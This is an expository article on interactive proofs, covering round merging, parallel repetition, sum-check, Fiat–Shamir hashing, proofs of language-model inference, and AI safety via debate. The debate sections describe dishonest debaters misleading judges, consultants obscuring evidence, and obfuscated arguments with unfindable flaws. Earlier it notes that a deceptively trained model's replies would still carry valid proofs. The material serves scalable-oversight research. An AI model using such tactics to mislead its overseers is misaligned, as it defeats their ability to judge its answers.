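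Miklos Santha constructed an oracle, a source of answers that both players and the referee may consult, with which AM games can settle problems that MA games cannot. The swap from MA to AM works with any oracle because it uses the referee's verdicts without examining how the referee reaches them. A general swap from AM to MA would therefore need to use more than the verdicts. Such a swap may still exist, because under plausible assumptions about how large certain circuits must be, both classes equal NP, the class of problems whose true claims have short proofs that a reader can check without coins.

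### Merging a longer conversation

The same swap shortens longer games. Suppose Merlin sends x, Arthur replies with coins y, and Merlin finishes with z. The shorter game goes as follows.

1. Arthur sends t independent coin strings, y₁ to y_t.
2. Merlin sends one x and a separate reply zᵢ to each yᵢ.
3. The referee accepts if the original referee would have accepted (x, yᵢ, zᵢ) for every i, or for most of them if honest proofs can fail.

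Merlin can now send his first and last messages together, which reduces the protocol from three messages to two. Merlin must use the same x in all t copies. If he could choose a new x for each copy, he could fit it to that copy's coins, and adding copies would no longer make up for the swap.

A longer game continues on all t copies, which Babai and Moran call boards, and the players can swap turns again. Repeating this step reduces any constant number of rounds to one, in which each player sends one message. This also works for private-coin protocols, because the Goldwasser–Sipser conversion adds only a small, fixed number of messages.

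The messages grow quickly with each swap. If Merlin's messages have 100 bits each, the first swap creates 68 boards. His next message must then contain x and 68 replies, or 6,900 bits, and a longer message needs more copies at the next swap. Even if every swap multiplied the number of boards by only 68, ten swaps would produce about 2 × 10¹⁸ boards. The theorem guarantees only that, for a fixed number of swaps, the total length is polynomial in the length of the original conversation.

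Babai and Moran kept the number of boards from growing by having Arthur pick one at random after Merlin has sent x and all his replies. The game then continues on that board alone. The players first have to repeat the original game enough times to make Merlin's chance of winning with a false claim tiny. Seeing the coins early will then almost certainly improve his position greatly on only a few boards, and Arthur's random choice will probably miss them. Arthur and Merlin can make this change throughout the game at once, which halves the number of messages, however many there are.

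The number of messages can be halved only a constant number of times, because each halving increases the conversation's total length in bits. Reducing 1,024 messages to two takes nine halvings. If each halving squares the length, a conversation of 10,000 bits grows to 10^2,048 bits. William Aiello, Shafi Goldwasser and Johan Håstad constructed an oracle relative to which no method can reduce the number of messages by more than a constant factor.

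A protocol has polynomially many rounds if the number of rounds can grow with the length of the input, for instance with one round for each variable in a formula. Such protocols can prove every true claim in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. If two messages were always enough, AM would equal PSPACE. *Parallel Repetition for Post-Quantum Arguments* (Huang and Kalai, 2025) points out that this would collapse the polynomial hierarchy, a series of complexity classes above NP that most theorists believe has no largest class. The sum-check protocol, a standard protocol with this many rounds, therefore probably has no general two-message replacement.

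### When the prover's power is limited

The swap can fail if the original protocol is sound only against provers with limited computing power. Suppose a prover claims that all the answers in a list of a million are correct, when two thirds are wrong. The verifier can check any single answer itself. The prover sends a 256-bit hash of the list, built so that the prover can later reveal one entry and show that it belongs to the hashed list. The verifier then asks for entries at random positions. The hash commits the prover to one list as long as the prover cannot find two lists with the same hash. Each random entry is correct with probability 1/3, so checking five entries keeps the chance of accepting the false claim below 1%.

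Announcing 166 positions in advance offers no protection, even though the formula 2^m · 3⁻ᵗ suggests that this would work just as well for a 256-bit proof. The prover corrects those 166 entries, leaves the rest as they are, hashes the new list and passes with certainty.

The formula applies only if every false 256-bit message fails most tests. But a vast number of lists share each hash, so for any hash and any test, some reply would pass. The original protocol is sound only because the prover cannot find such a reply once it has sent the hash. If the prover knows the positions before it sends the hash, it can build a list that passes the test at those positions.

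Protocols that are sound only against computationally limited provers are called arguments rather than proofs, and merging their rounds in this way can destroy their soundness. Wee, in *On Round-Efficient Argument Systems*, constructed examples with three and four messages. Pass and Venkitasubramaniam (2019) show in *Is it Easier to Prove Theorems that are Guaranteed to be True?* that merging the rounds of a public-coin argument would preserve its computational soundness if there were no one-way functions, not even ones that are hard to invert only for some input lengths. Such functions probably do exist, so a designer who wants to merge the rounds of an argument needs a separate proof that the result is sound.

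### Asking independent copies at the same time

In parallel repetition, the verifier runs k copies of a protocol side by side with independent coins and accepts only if all of them accept. Unlike swapping messages, this keeps the original order within each copy, so each challenge still comes after the message it tests. In sequential repetition, the verifier finishes one copy before starting the next, so twenty copies of a five-round protocol take 100 rounds, compared with five in parallel.

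Repeating a protocol k times in sequence reduces the soundness error from s to sᵏ for any single prover, as long as the verifier draws new coins each time. In parallel repetition, the prover sees the challenges of all the copies before it answers any of them. *Quantum Strategies and Local Operations* (2010) identifies the risk that the prover might not treat the copies independently.

A prover with unlimited power gains nothing from this, and the error still falls to sᵏ. For public coins, we can show this by working backwards from the end of the game. At each point, we assign each copy a value equal to the prover's best chance of winning that copy from its current position. When the verifier moves, its coins in different copies are independent, so the average of the product of these values equals the product of their averages. When the prover moves, it maximizes the product by maximizing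 each factor. The prover therefore does best by playing each copy as if it were the only one.

When provers have limited computing power, parallel repetition reduces the error of some protocols but not others. Bellare, Impagliazzo and Naor found in *Does parallel repetition reduce the error in computationally sound protocols?* (1997) that it does not reduce the error of some four-message protocols at all. Haitner (2009) illustrates the problem with a guessing game that uses safes and leaves out the claim the protocol is meant to test.

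1. The verifier locks a random bit in a safe and sends the safe.
2. The prover sends back a different safe with a bit of its own.
3. The verifier sends its key.
4. The prover sends its key, and the verifier accepts if the two bits match.

In a single copy, a cheating prover has to guess, so it passes with probability 1/2. In two parallel copies, it can send each verifier's safe to the other verifier, then forward the keys when they arrive. Both verifiers then compare the same two bits, b₁ and b₂, and accept whenever b₁ = b₂. The prover therefore passes both copies with probability 1/2, compared with 1/4 for independent guesses. The safes stand for cryptographic commitments, which a prover with unlimited computing power could open on its own.

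The original examples needed a longer protocol each time the number of copies increased. *Parallel Repetition of Computationally Sound Protocols Revisited* (Pietrzak and Wikström, 2012) gives a single eight-message protocol whose error stays above a constant for any polynomial number of copies.

The trick depends on the verifier's private coins. In a public-coin protocol, the verifier's messages in the other copies are only random bits, which the prover could have produced itself, and parallel repetition does reduce the error. It also reduces the error in every protocol with at most three messages, even with private coins. Huang and Kalai extend both results to cheating provers with quantum computers. For public-coin protocols with m messages and k copies, the exponent in their bound grows with k/m², so a ten-message protocol may need many more copies than a two-message one.

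For other arguments, Haitner's *A Parallel Repetition Theorem for Any Interactive Argument* gives a simple fix. In each round, the verifier stops and accepts with a small probability. This slightly raises the error of a single copy, but the error of many parallel copies then falls exponentially.

Parallel copies can also fail to help when the verifier questions two provers that cannot communicate, even if both have unlimited power. In an example Uriel Feige published in 1991, the verifier sends each prover a random bit. Both must name the same prover and state the bit that prover received. One of them always has to guess the other's bit, so they win with probability at most 1/2.

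Suppose the verifier plays two copies at once. The provers agree beforehand to name A in the first copy and B in the second. Prover A answers both copies with the bit it received in the first, and prover B answers both with the bit it received in the second. If these two bits are equal, which has probability 1/2, the provers win both copies. Ran Raz proved that with enough copies the error of any one-round, two-prover game does fall exponentially, provided it starts below 1. But according to *A Tight Parallel Repetition Theorem for Partially Simulatable Interactive Arguments* (2021), the rate in his bound is slower than sᵏ and gets worse as the provers' answers get longer.

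## One challenge after each message: the sum-check protocol and challenges made by hashing

In the sum-check protocol, a prover convinces a verifier that a very long list of numbers, all given by one formula, adds up to a certain total. Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan introduced it in 1990. The prover sends one short message for each variable in the formula, and the verifier answers each message with a random number. The coins are public, meaning the verifier reveals each number as soon as it draws it. But a prover that learns even one number before sending the message that number tests can nearly always get a false total accepted.

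### From a long sum to a single value

The formula is a polynomial g in n variables. The prover claims that the values of g at all 2ⁿ combinations of zeros and ones add up to v. With 30 variables, a verifier that added them itself would have to evaluate g about a billion times. All arithmetic is done in a finite field F, such as the integers modulo a prime, and no variable in g is raised to a power higher than d.

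1. The prover sends a polynomial q₁ in a single variable X. An honest prover puts X in place of x₁ and adds up g over all the zeros and ones of the other variables.
2. The verifier checks that q₁ has degree at most d and that q₁(0) + q₁(1) = v.
3. The verifier draws r₁ at random from the whole field and sends it. The prover must now show that g, with x₁ fixed at r₁, sums to q₁(r₁) over the remaining variables.
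4. They do the same for x₂, x₃ and so on. When every variable has a fixed value, the verifier computes g(r₁, …, rₙ) itself and accepts if it equals qₙ(rₙ).

If v is wrong, the honest q₁ fails the sum test, so the prover has to send a different polynomial. Two different polynomials of degree at most d agree at no more than d points, so a random r₁ hits a point of agreement with probability at most d/|F|, where |F| is the size of the field. Otherwise, the prover is left with another false claim, with one fewer variable. If no round's random value hits a point of agreement, the prover ends with a false claim about a single value of g, which the verifier checks by computing that value.

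Over n rounds the soundness error is at most n·d/|F|. For 30 variables, degree 3 and a field of 2¹²⁴ elements, the error is below 2⁻¹¹⁷. *Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol* (Garvía Bosshard, Bootle and Sprenger, 2024) gives a computer-checked proof of a bound of this form. It states the bound using the total degree of g and notes that using the degree in each variable gives a tighter one.

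The verifier still needs the value of g at one random point. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a paper on proving how a language model was trained, notes that sum-check only reduces a claim to a smaller one, which still has to be checked.

### A false total, with and without advance notice

Let g = x₁ + 2x₁x₂ over the integers modulo 101. Its values at (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) are 0, 0, 1 and 3, so the true total is 4, but the prover claims it is 5.

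The honest first message is g(X, 0) + g(X, 1) = 4X, which fails the test because 0 + 4 is not 5. The prover sends 5X instead, which passes. The polynomials 5X and 4X agree only at 0, so the prover gets away with this message only if the challenge is 0.

If the first challenge is 7, the prover must defend a total of 35, while the true total is 28. The honest second message is 7 + 14X, but the prover sends 7 + 21X, which sums to 35. The two messages agree only at 0. If the second challenge is 10, the verifier computes g(7, 10) = 147, which is 46 modulo 101. The prover's message gives 217, which is 15 modulo 101, so the verifier rejects. Over both rounds, the prover's chance of escaping detection is 201/10,201, or 1.97%, just under the bound of 2/101.

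Now suppose the prover knows before it starts that the first challenge will be 7. It sends 35X + 86. This passes the sum test, because 86 + 121 = 207, which is 5 modulo 101. At X = 7 the message equals 331, which is 28 modulo 101, and 4X is also 28 there. The prover's next claim is therefore true, so it answers honestly from then on and the verifier accepts whatever the second challenge is.

Advance notice of the second challenge alone would also be enough. The prover would send 5X, then choose a false second message that agrees with the honest one at the known point. (The one safe value in this example is 51, which is ½ modulo 101. A linear polynomial's value there is always half of the total it claims, so a false total gives a false value.)

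The prover can't send all its messages first either. With 20 variables, the last message alone would need about 10³⁸ versions, one for each possible set of earlier challenges.

The degree check matters as much as the order. Modulo 101, X¹⁰⁰ equals 1 for every X except 0. The polynomial 4X + 1 − X¹⁰⁰ therefore agrees with 4X at every point except 0, and it passes the sum test because 1 + 4 = 5. If the verifier skipped the degree check, a prover who sent this polynomial would pass the round with probability 100/101.

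### IP = PSPACE

Sum-check can count the solutions of a logical formula. True becomes 1, false becomes 0, "not x" becomes 1 − x, and "x and y" becomes xy. The formula "x₁ and not x₂" becomes x₁(1 − x₂), which is 1 at its only solution and 0 at the other three combinations. The total over all combinations is the number of solutions, so a prover can show that a formula has no solution by proving that the total is 0. For a formula with n variables, the field needs a prime larger than 2ⁿ, or a large count could wrap around to 0. Nobody knows how to write a short conventional proof of this for every formula that has no solution.

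Adi Shamir soon extended the method to formulas with quantifiers, such as "for every x there is a y such that …". Deciding whether these formulas are true is as hard as any problem in PSPACE. "For every" becomes a product instead of a sum, and each product can double the polynomial's degree, so the usual version of the protocol adds rounds to bring the degree back down. Conversely, a computer with polynomial memory can calculate the prover's best chance of convincing the verifier in any interactive proof by going through the possible conversations one at a time. Interactive proofs therefore exist for exactly the problems in PSPACE, a result written as IP = PSPACE.

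The theorem puts no useful limit on the honest prover's work. For a computation with S bits of memory, the original prover needed time exponential in S·log S, according to *Efficiently Batching Unambiguous Interactive Proofs* (Berger, Goyal and colleagues, 2025). In 2008 Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum published a protocol, known as GKR, for provers that can do little more than run the computation. It treats the computation as a layered circuit. The prover states the output, and a sum-check turns the claim about each layer into a claim about the layer below it, at a random point. The last claim is about the input, so the verifier can check it. The verifier's work grows with the number of layers and only slowly with the size of each layer, so the method suits wide, shallow computations.

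### Making the challenges with a hash

A live verifier has to answer every message. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system for proving what a language model computed, and one of the system's proofs uses about a million challenges. If each challenge took a separate exchange over a network with a 50-millisecond delay, the delays alone would add up to about 14 hours.

Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir proposed a way to avoid this in 1986. The prover computes each challenge itself by applying a public hash function to the statement and all its messages so far. In the example, it hashes g, the claimed total 5 and the message 5X, and takes the result modulo 101 as r₁. It then adds its second message to the input and hashes again to get r₂. Anyone can later recompute the hashes and check the proof, without trusting whoever was present when the prover made it.

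Hashing restores the order because the prover must settle on a message before it can calculate the challenge. If it changes 5X to 35X + 86 in the hope that the challenge will be 7, it gets a new challenge, which has a 1 in 101 chance of being 7. The method needs public coins. In the private-coin graph protocol, a prover that could calculate the verifier's coin would know which answer to give.

But the prover can try again in private. In the example, 101 linear polynomials pass the first sum test, and 100 of them agree with 4X at exactly one point. If the prover hashes them all, it has a 63% chance of finding at least one whose challenge is the point where it agrees with 4X. If it finds none, it can make about 10,000 further attempts in the second round, and one of them is almost certain to work. A live verifier would catch the same prover 98% of the time.

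A larger field makes each attempt less likely to succeed. If the error is 2⁻⁴⁰ per try, the probability that at least one of 2⁴⁰ tries succeeds is 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. At a billion hashes a second, these tries take 18 minutes. A live verifier with the same error would reject about a trillion false proofs, on average, before accepting one. For hashed challenges, the usual bound on the soundness error is Q times the error of the worst round, where Q is the number of hashes the prover can compute.

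The worst round matters because the prover can retry each round separately. Suppose a protocol repeats a check 20 times in sequence, and a cheating prover passes each check with probability 1/2. Against a live verifier, its chance of passing all 20 is about one in a million. With hashed challenges, it can vary its message in each round until it gets a challenge it can pass, which takes only about 40 hashes in total. If the checks run in parallel, a single hash sets all 20 challenges and the prover needs about a million tries. Sum-check doesn't have this weakness because its error bound already accounts for the fact that one lucky round is enough for the prover to succeed.

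Solberg puts the error per round at 2⁻¹⁰³, so even 2⁸⁰ hashes would give a cheating prover at most one chance in eight million. Part of this margin comes from a puzzle that makes each retry take more work. The prover must solve it, using about a billion (2³⁰) hashes, before the hash selects which parts of the committed data the prover must reveal. An honest prover solves the puzzle once, but a cheating one must solve it for each attempt. Without the puzzle, the error at that step would be about 2⁻⁷³.

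### What the hash has to cover

If the hash leaves out part of the statement, the prover can choose that part after it knows the challenges. Suppose the hash covers the claimed total and the prover's messages but not g. The prover sends 5X and 7 + 21X as before, and the hashes are 7 and 10. The proof would fail with g, because g(7, 10) is 46 and the prover needs 15. So the prover replaces g with g + 70, whose value at that point is 116, which is 15 modulo 101. The challenges stay the same because the hash doesn't cover g, and every check passes even though g + 70 sums to 82 instead of the claimed 5.

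If g contained the weights of a neural network, the prover would have chosen the network after seeing the test. *VRMaaS* (2026) is a design for proving the scores of reward models, which grade another model's answers during training. To keep the prover from doing this, it hashes the request, the commitment to the model's weights and every earlier message before each challenge. Garvía Bosshard and colleagues cite a published protocol whose description left certain values out of the hash, a flaw that affected several implementations.

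### False statements that pass the test

Even with a complete hash, the usual soundness proofs for the Fiat–Shamir method don't fully cover real hash functions. Cryptographers usually write these proofs in the random oracle model, which treats the hash as a completely random function that everyone can query, but a real hash function is a short public program. For years, the only protocols known to be sound with a random function and unsound with every real hash function were artificial ones designed to fail.

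In *How to Prove False Statements*, Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov (2025) found the same failure in a standard GKR-based argument of a kind already in use. For every choice of hash function, they construct a circuit and an accepted proof of a false statement about the circuit's output. Given any circuit and any desired output, they can also write a second circuit that computes the same function but for which the verifier accepts a proof of that output. Any guarantee must therefore depend on how the circuit is written, not only on what it computes.

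Broadly, the attack works because a circuit can include the hash function's program, which no circuit could do with a truly random function. The prover fixes the circuit before the challenge, as the rules require, but the circuit can use challenges that were supposed to be unpredictable in its calculations.

Garvía Bosshard and colleagues describe sum-check as one of the few interactive proofs that can use hashed challenges without the random-oracle assumption. The attack does not contradict this, because it targets a larger argument that combines GKR with a commitment to data chosen by the prover. *Soundness of the GKR Protocol for Sparse-Merkle Updates, with a Machine-Checked Core* (2026) explicitly limits its computer-checked proof to GKR with truly random challenges and does not cover the hashed version.

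One remedy is to choose a hash function too complex for the circuit to compute. This is awkward for recursive proofs, in which one proof certifies that a verifier accepted another, because their circuits have to compute hashes. In 2025, Gal Arnon and Eylon Yogev instead proposed adding a special proof of work to the hashing, and they proved in an idealized model that this stops the known type of attack. Neither remedy comes with a proof of security for an actual hash function.

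The practical danger is disputed. In *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, the security writer Bruce Schneier calls the result exciting in theory, but he describes the situations where it applies as "still highly contrived" and expects no real-world attacks to follow. That seems right when the verifier chooses the circuit itself or takes it from a trusted source. It is less reassuring when the prover supplies the circuit, because a dishonest prover has an incentive to design one that allows the attack.

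### Proving that a neural network was run

A customer who sends a prompt to a hosted language model can't tell whether the provider substituted a cheaper model. Sum-check can verify which model was used because most of a neural network's computation is matrix multiplication.

To apply it, the prover turns each table of numbers into a polynomial that equals the table's entries when its variables are set to 0 or 1. For instance, x₁ + 2x₁x₂ represents the table 0, 0, 1, 3. For a product C = AB of 1,024 × 1,024 matrices, the verifier picks a random point and the prover states the value of C's polynomial at that point. That value is a sum of 1,024 products, so a sum-check with ten rounds reduces the claim to one value of A's polynomial and one of B's. The prover can commit to the matrices beforehand and then reveal only the values the challenges require, whereas Freivalds' check requires the verifier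 to read all three matrices.

Solberg's system, Sable, works through the model from the output to the input. It checks steps that are not matrix products, such as rounding, against fixed tables. The prover commits to the weights and intermediate results before it computes the challenges that test them. Committing is among the steps that take the most computation, but a verifier that can return the prover to a saved state can avoid much of the hashing.

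Working in a finite field gives a dishonest prover another way to cheat. Modulo 101, for example, claiming that a total is 105 is the same as claiming that it is 4. Sable uses a prime close to 2³¹, and the sums in a large model can come near it, so the proof must also show that every intermediate number stays in a range where it cannot wrap around.

The proof also requires an exact definition of the model. Ordinary floating-point results can change with the order in which a processor adds numbers, and one changed token can change all the later ones. Solberg therefore replaces the model with an integer-only version, which the provider has to serve. On a standard text set, the integer version of Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, picks the same most likely token as the usual 16-bit version at 86.3% of positions. The integer version's perplexity, a measure of how badly it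 predicts text, is 8.3% higher.

In November 2026 Anthropic published FlashProve, a prototype for the same task. The table combines Solberg's measurements with those reported in Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026).

| | Sable | FlashProve |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen2.5-32B | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion active per token |
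| Length of text | 4,096 tokens | 1,024 tokens |
| Proving speed on one GPU | 92.5 seconds, or 44 tokens a second | about 110 tokens a second |
| Size of proof | 134.8 MiB | 18.78 MB |
| Time to check on a single core or thread | 19 seconds | about 21 seconds |
| Cost compared with running the model | 41 to 50 times | about 72 to 94 times |
| Weights stay secret | no | yes |

The cost ratios have different baselines, because Solberg compares proving with his own integer software and Anthropic compares it with vLLM, a widely used serving program. Solberg says a FlashProve proof by default checks only the token that follows the text, while a Sable proof covers every token of the reply. He puts the cost of a 4,096-token proof at 6.4 cents at public GPU prices.

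Proofs of this kind have become much faster. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that an earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same Llama model. Spot checks are faster still. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured 388.3 seconds to prove a run of the smaller Llama-2-7B with an older system, zkLLM. The paper's own method commits to all intermediate values in 5.8 milliseconds and reveals only those along sampled paths through the network. Like any spot check, it can miss a change outside the parts it samples.

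Each Sable proof reveals a few random pieces of the encoded weights. Solberg calculates that about 19,000 proofs would be enough to reconstruct the whole model, so he recommends Sable only for models whose weights are already public. FlashProve hides the weights, but Anthropic does not promise that FlashProve's paper, computer-checked protocol and running code all match.

### A proven computation can still give a wrong answer

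A proof from Sable shows that a particular integer model, given a particular prompt and random seed, produces a particular reply. The proven statement includes the rule for when the model stops, because otherwise a provider could cut an answer short and prove the shortened version. It also includes the full prompt, so a provider cannot add hidden instructions without changing the statement. The seed depends on a random number from the customer, which prevents the provider from trying many seeds and keeping the reply it likes best. A provider could still refuse requests until a customer's number gives a seed that suits it, so Solberg suggests that customers count refusals.

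None of this guarantees that the reply is correct. If a model reads a company's records and wrongly reports that the company has broken no laws, the proof of that report is as valid as the proof of a correct one. A model trained to deceive would also produce replies with valid proofs. With a language model, the proven statement is about the calculation that produced the answer, whereas when a prover uses sum-check to show that a formula has no solutions, the proven statement is the answer itself.

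Such a proof is useful when the customer doubts which model was run. An outside evaluator can confirm that the public is getting the same model the evaluator tested. A developer that rents a reward model through *VRMaaS* can check that each score came from the agreed model, but the model may still have given a bad answer a high score.

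## Turn order in debate between two AI provers

In the protocols so far, a single prover faces a verifier whose random challenges expose false claims. Debate adds a second prover to look for the errors. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed it for training AI systems on questions too hard for a person to judge alone. Two debaters, Alice and Bob, argue before a judge, who takes the verifier's place. The debaters may be copies of the same model.

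1. Alice and Bob see a question, and each states an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
3. The judge reads the exchange and names the winner.

Suppose a judge asks two debaters where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The debate follows this one line of argument and doesn't cover other considerations, such as beaches or weather. If Alice had responded to Bali by proposing Hawaii, she would have lost by admitting that Alaska was not the best choice. When both debaters argue as well as possible, the result of this one line depends on all the arguments they could have made, just as one game between strong Go players is evidence about the opening move.

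### "There is" and "for all"

Irving and colleagues work out what each extra turn adds by replacing the judge with a fast program H. Alice chooses a statement x to make H accept, and Bob then chooses a reply y to make H reject. Alice can therefore win exactly when there is an x such that, for all y, H accepts. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for all" to this condition.

| Number of statements | What perfect play decides | Class of problems |
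|---|---|---|
| 0 | whether H accepts the question | P |
| 1 | whether there is an x that H accepts | NP |
| 2 | whether there is an x that H accepts for all y | second level of the polynomial hierarchy |
| fixed number n | n alternating "there is" and "for all" | nth level of the hierarchy |
| grows with the question | as many alternations as statements | PSPACE |

In an Arthur–Merlin game, the players can reduce any fixed number of rounds to one, because a modest sample of Arthur's possible coin flips is enough to represent all of them. This argument fails for debate because Bob doesn't choose his replies at random. He may have only one winning reply among billions, and a sample would almost certainly miss it. If the levels of the hierarchy are all different, as most theorists believe, each extra turn lets a debate settle problems that shorter debates cannot.

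The last row of the table gives the result DEBATE = PSPACE. Any problem in PSPACE can be expressed as a formula that alternates "there is" and "for all", and two debaters can settle it by having one choose values for the "there is" variables and the other for the "for all" variables. Conversely, any problem that debate can settle is in PSPACE, for the same reason as in IP = PSPACE.

Irving and colleagues give the example of counting primes. There are 18 primes up to 64, but suppose Alice claims 19. She must split her count between the two halves, so she says 11 up to 32 and 8 from 33 to 64. The first count is correct and the second is one too high. Bob picks the second half, and Alice must split her 8 between 33–48 and 49–64. After six splits she has to defend a claim about a single number, perhaps that 63 is prime, and the judge only has to check that number. For all numbers up to 2⁶⁰, about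 10¹⁸ of them, 60 splits are enough.

Alice has to state both counts before Bob picks a half, because if he picked first, she would put the extra prime in the other half. Her counts are a commitment, and Bob's choice is a challenge that doesn't need to be random because he knows where the error is. A judge who picked halves by coin flip would follow the error through all six splits in only one of 64 debates on average.

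The sum-check protocol also covers all of PSPACE, but it needs a formula for the whole computation. In a debate, the judge only has to settle one small question at the end, and can do so by consulting an oracle, such as human judgment or a database. *How to Avoid Debate* notes that DEBATE = PSPACE still holds when the computation uses an oracle, whereas IP = PSPACE does not. (Protocols with one prover and an oracle need extra assumptions.)

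### The last word, and statements made at the same time

Whoever speaks second can adapt to what the first speaker has said. Irving and colleagues measured this advantage in a game with images of handwritten digits. Both debaters see the image, and one argues for the true digit while the other argues for a false one. They take turns revealing one non-blank pixel at a time to the judge, a neural network trained to recognize digits from a few random pixels. They can't lie about the pixels, but they can choose ones that mislead the judge.

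In one version, the liar must name a false digit at the start, and the judge decides between the two named digits. In the other, the liar wins if the judge believes any false digit at the end. The table shows how often the honest debater won.

| Pixels revealed | The liar's digit | Honest debater moves first | Honest debater moves second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | not fixed | 51.0% | 68.4% |
| 4 | named at the start | 83.8% | 86.7% |
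| 6 | not fixed | 67.4% | 81.5% |
| 6 | named at the start | 87.4% | 90.4% |

Moving second raised a debater's win rate by 14 to 17 percentage points when the liar did not have to commit to a digit, but by only about 3 points when it did. Requiring the commitment also raised the honest debater's average win rate from 59.7% to 85.2% with four pixels, and from 74.4% to 88.9% with six. Without a debate, the judge was right 48.2% of the time when shown four random pixels and 59.4% when shown six.

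Debaters can also speak simultaneously, each seeing everything from earlier rounds but not what the other is about to say. This removes the advantage of moving second, but Irving and colleagues warn that such a game may be noisier and harder to learn. A debater may have to choose at random to stay unpredictable, as in rock-paper-scissors. In the prime example, Bob would have to pick a half without seeing the counts. The debaters can restore turn-taking by alternately leaving their statements empty, but this doubles the number of rounds. Another way to offset the second mover's advantage is to keep the turns and play each debate twice with the order reversed, which gives the judge twice as much to read.

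Keeping the debaters' messages secret from each other makes the protocol more powerful. *Competing-Provers Protocols for Circuit Evaluation* (Kol and Raz, 2014) describes a model in which the verifier questions two opposing provers over private channels. Uriel Feige and Joe Kilian had shown that one round of such questions is enough for all of PSPACE, and that polynomially many rounds decide every problem solvable in exponential time. Kol and Raz found that extra rounds reduce communication. With r rounds, the number of bits sent for a circuit with d layers grows with the r-th root of d. For a million layers, that factor is 1,000,000 with one round, 1,000 with two and 100 with three.

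### Experiments with language models

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Julian Michael and colleagues compared debate with consultancy, in which a single consultant argues for one answer and replies to the judge's questions. The experimenters assign the consultant a wrong answer half the time. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, judges were less accurate under consultancy than under debate in this experiment and in two from 2024, one led by Akbir Khan and the other by Zachary Kenton. In the human consultancies, many of the judges' errors arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

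Stronger models have opposite effects in debate and consultancy. Khan and colleagues found that more persuasive debaters led judges to more truthful answers. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that judges agreed with stronger consultants more often and were right less often.

Consultancy is an easy baseline to beat, however. In half the cases the judge hears only the wrong side, so debate could do better merely because the judge hears both. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) points out that if the consultant chooses its answer instead, a judge who believed everything would look excellent, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the correct answer more than 90% of the time on the paper's sample of math problems. Such a judge would give a model no reason to stay honest.

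They therefore measured how much better a debater or consultant does by arguing for the truth. The score is twice the difference between the probability that the judge gives the answer the model argues for when that answer is true and the same probability when it is false, so the maximum is 2. They tested debates of two and four turns, with sequential and simultaneous statements, on 100 grade-school math problems with GPT-4o mini as the judge. All four versions scored between 1.37 and 1.42, with no significant difference, while consultancy scored between 0.28 and 0.37.

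The judge's questions seemed to hurt its performance. Consultancy scored worse than a version in which the judge read a single argument and asked nothing, and worse than a judge with no help. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suspect that the conversation made this judge easier to manipulate.

Their result doesn't show that turn order is unimportant in general. They note that the theory predicts a benefit from extra turns only for harder problems, and that a school math problem may have no long chain of objections to follow. A test of the theory would need questions that the judge answers incorrectly after two statements but correctly after ten.

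Newer experiments try to separate the effect of debate from other influences. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) uses a consultancy in which no model has to defend an assigned falsehood, so the comparison depends more on whether a critic is present. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) records the judge's opinion before and after each debate or consultancy. Consultancy left accuracy about the same (51.25% before, 48.75% after). In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.85% to 90.40%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.26% to 78.95%. The fall narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.068), but it is a reason to test each judge before relying on it.

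### Questioning an earlier copy

A debater can leave a statement vague and decide later what it meant. Suppose Alice claims a company told its customers "promptly" about a data leak. If Bob shows that the notice took 40 days, she can say "promptly" meant within the legal limit of 60. If he finds a contract that required notice within 30 days, she can say she was counting from the end of the investigation. Each reply sounds reasonable because she chooses the meaning after hearing the objection.

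In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano added cross-examination to debate. Bob can question a copy of Alice that has not seen the later statements. He asks the copy how many days "promptly" allows and when the count starts. Since the copy doesn't know which objection is coming, it can't tailor its answer to that objection. This in effect commits Alice to one meaning of her first statement, even though she never wrote that meaning out.

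With language models this is easy to arrange. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) suggests running several copies of the model, or removing the earlier messages from its context before asking. The copies must not be able to communicate, or Alice could coordinate their answers.

In theory, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of problems whose true claims have proofs of up to exponential length. Such a proof can be too long to write down, but a copy of Alice can state any single line of it. A separate copy answers each question, so no answer can depend on the other questions, and together the answers behave like a fixed text. Bob then points to a faulty line, and the judge checks it. The result holds for debaters with unlimited computing power.

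### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Real debaters have limited computing power, which gives a dishonest debater another way to win. Suppose x is the product of two secret 300-digit primes, and Alice claims that x is prime. She divides the numbers from 2 up to the square root of x into ten intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor. Exactly one of these ten claims is false. Bob can run a fast primality test and learn that x is not prime, but the test doesn't reveal the factors, and nobody knows a fast way to find them. If he picks an interval at random, he has a one in ten chance of being right, and Alice then splits the interval he picked into ten more. To reach the factor, he would have to guess right about 300 times in a row.

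Barnes and Christiano called this an obfuscated argument. Cross-examination doesn't help, because Alice's answers are consistent. Every copy of her answers that the interval it is asked about contains no factor, and no copy can identify which of these answers is false.

Bob could claim that any argument, even a sound one, has a flaw somewhere, so the judge can't solve the problem by letting him win on that claim alone. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues note in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) that arguments with hard-to-find flaws arose naturally in Barnes's experiments, and they suspect that training would tend to produce them in some settings.

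### Writing out every step

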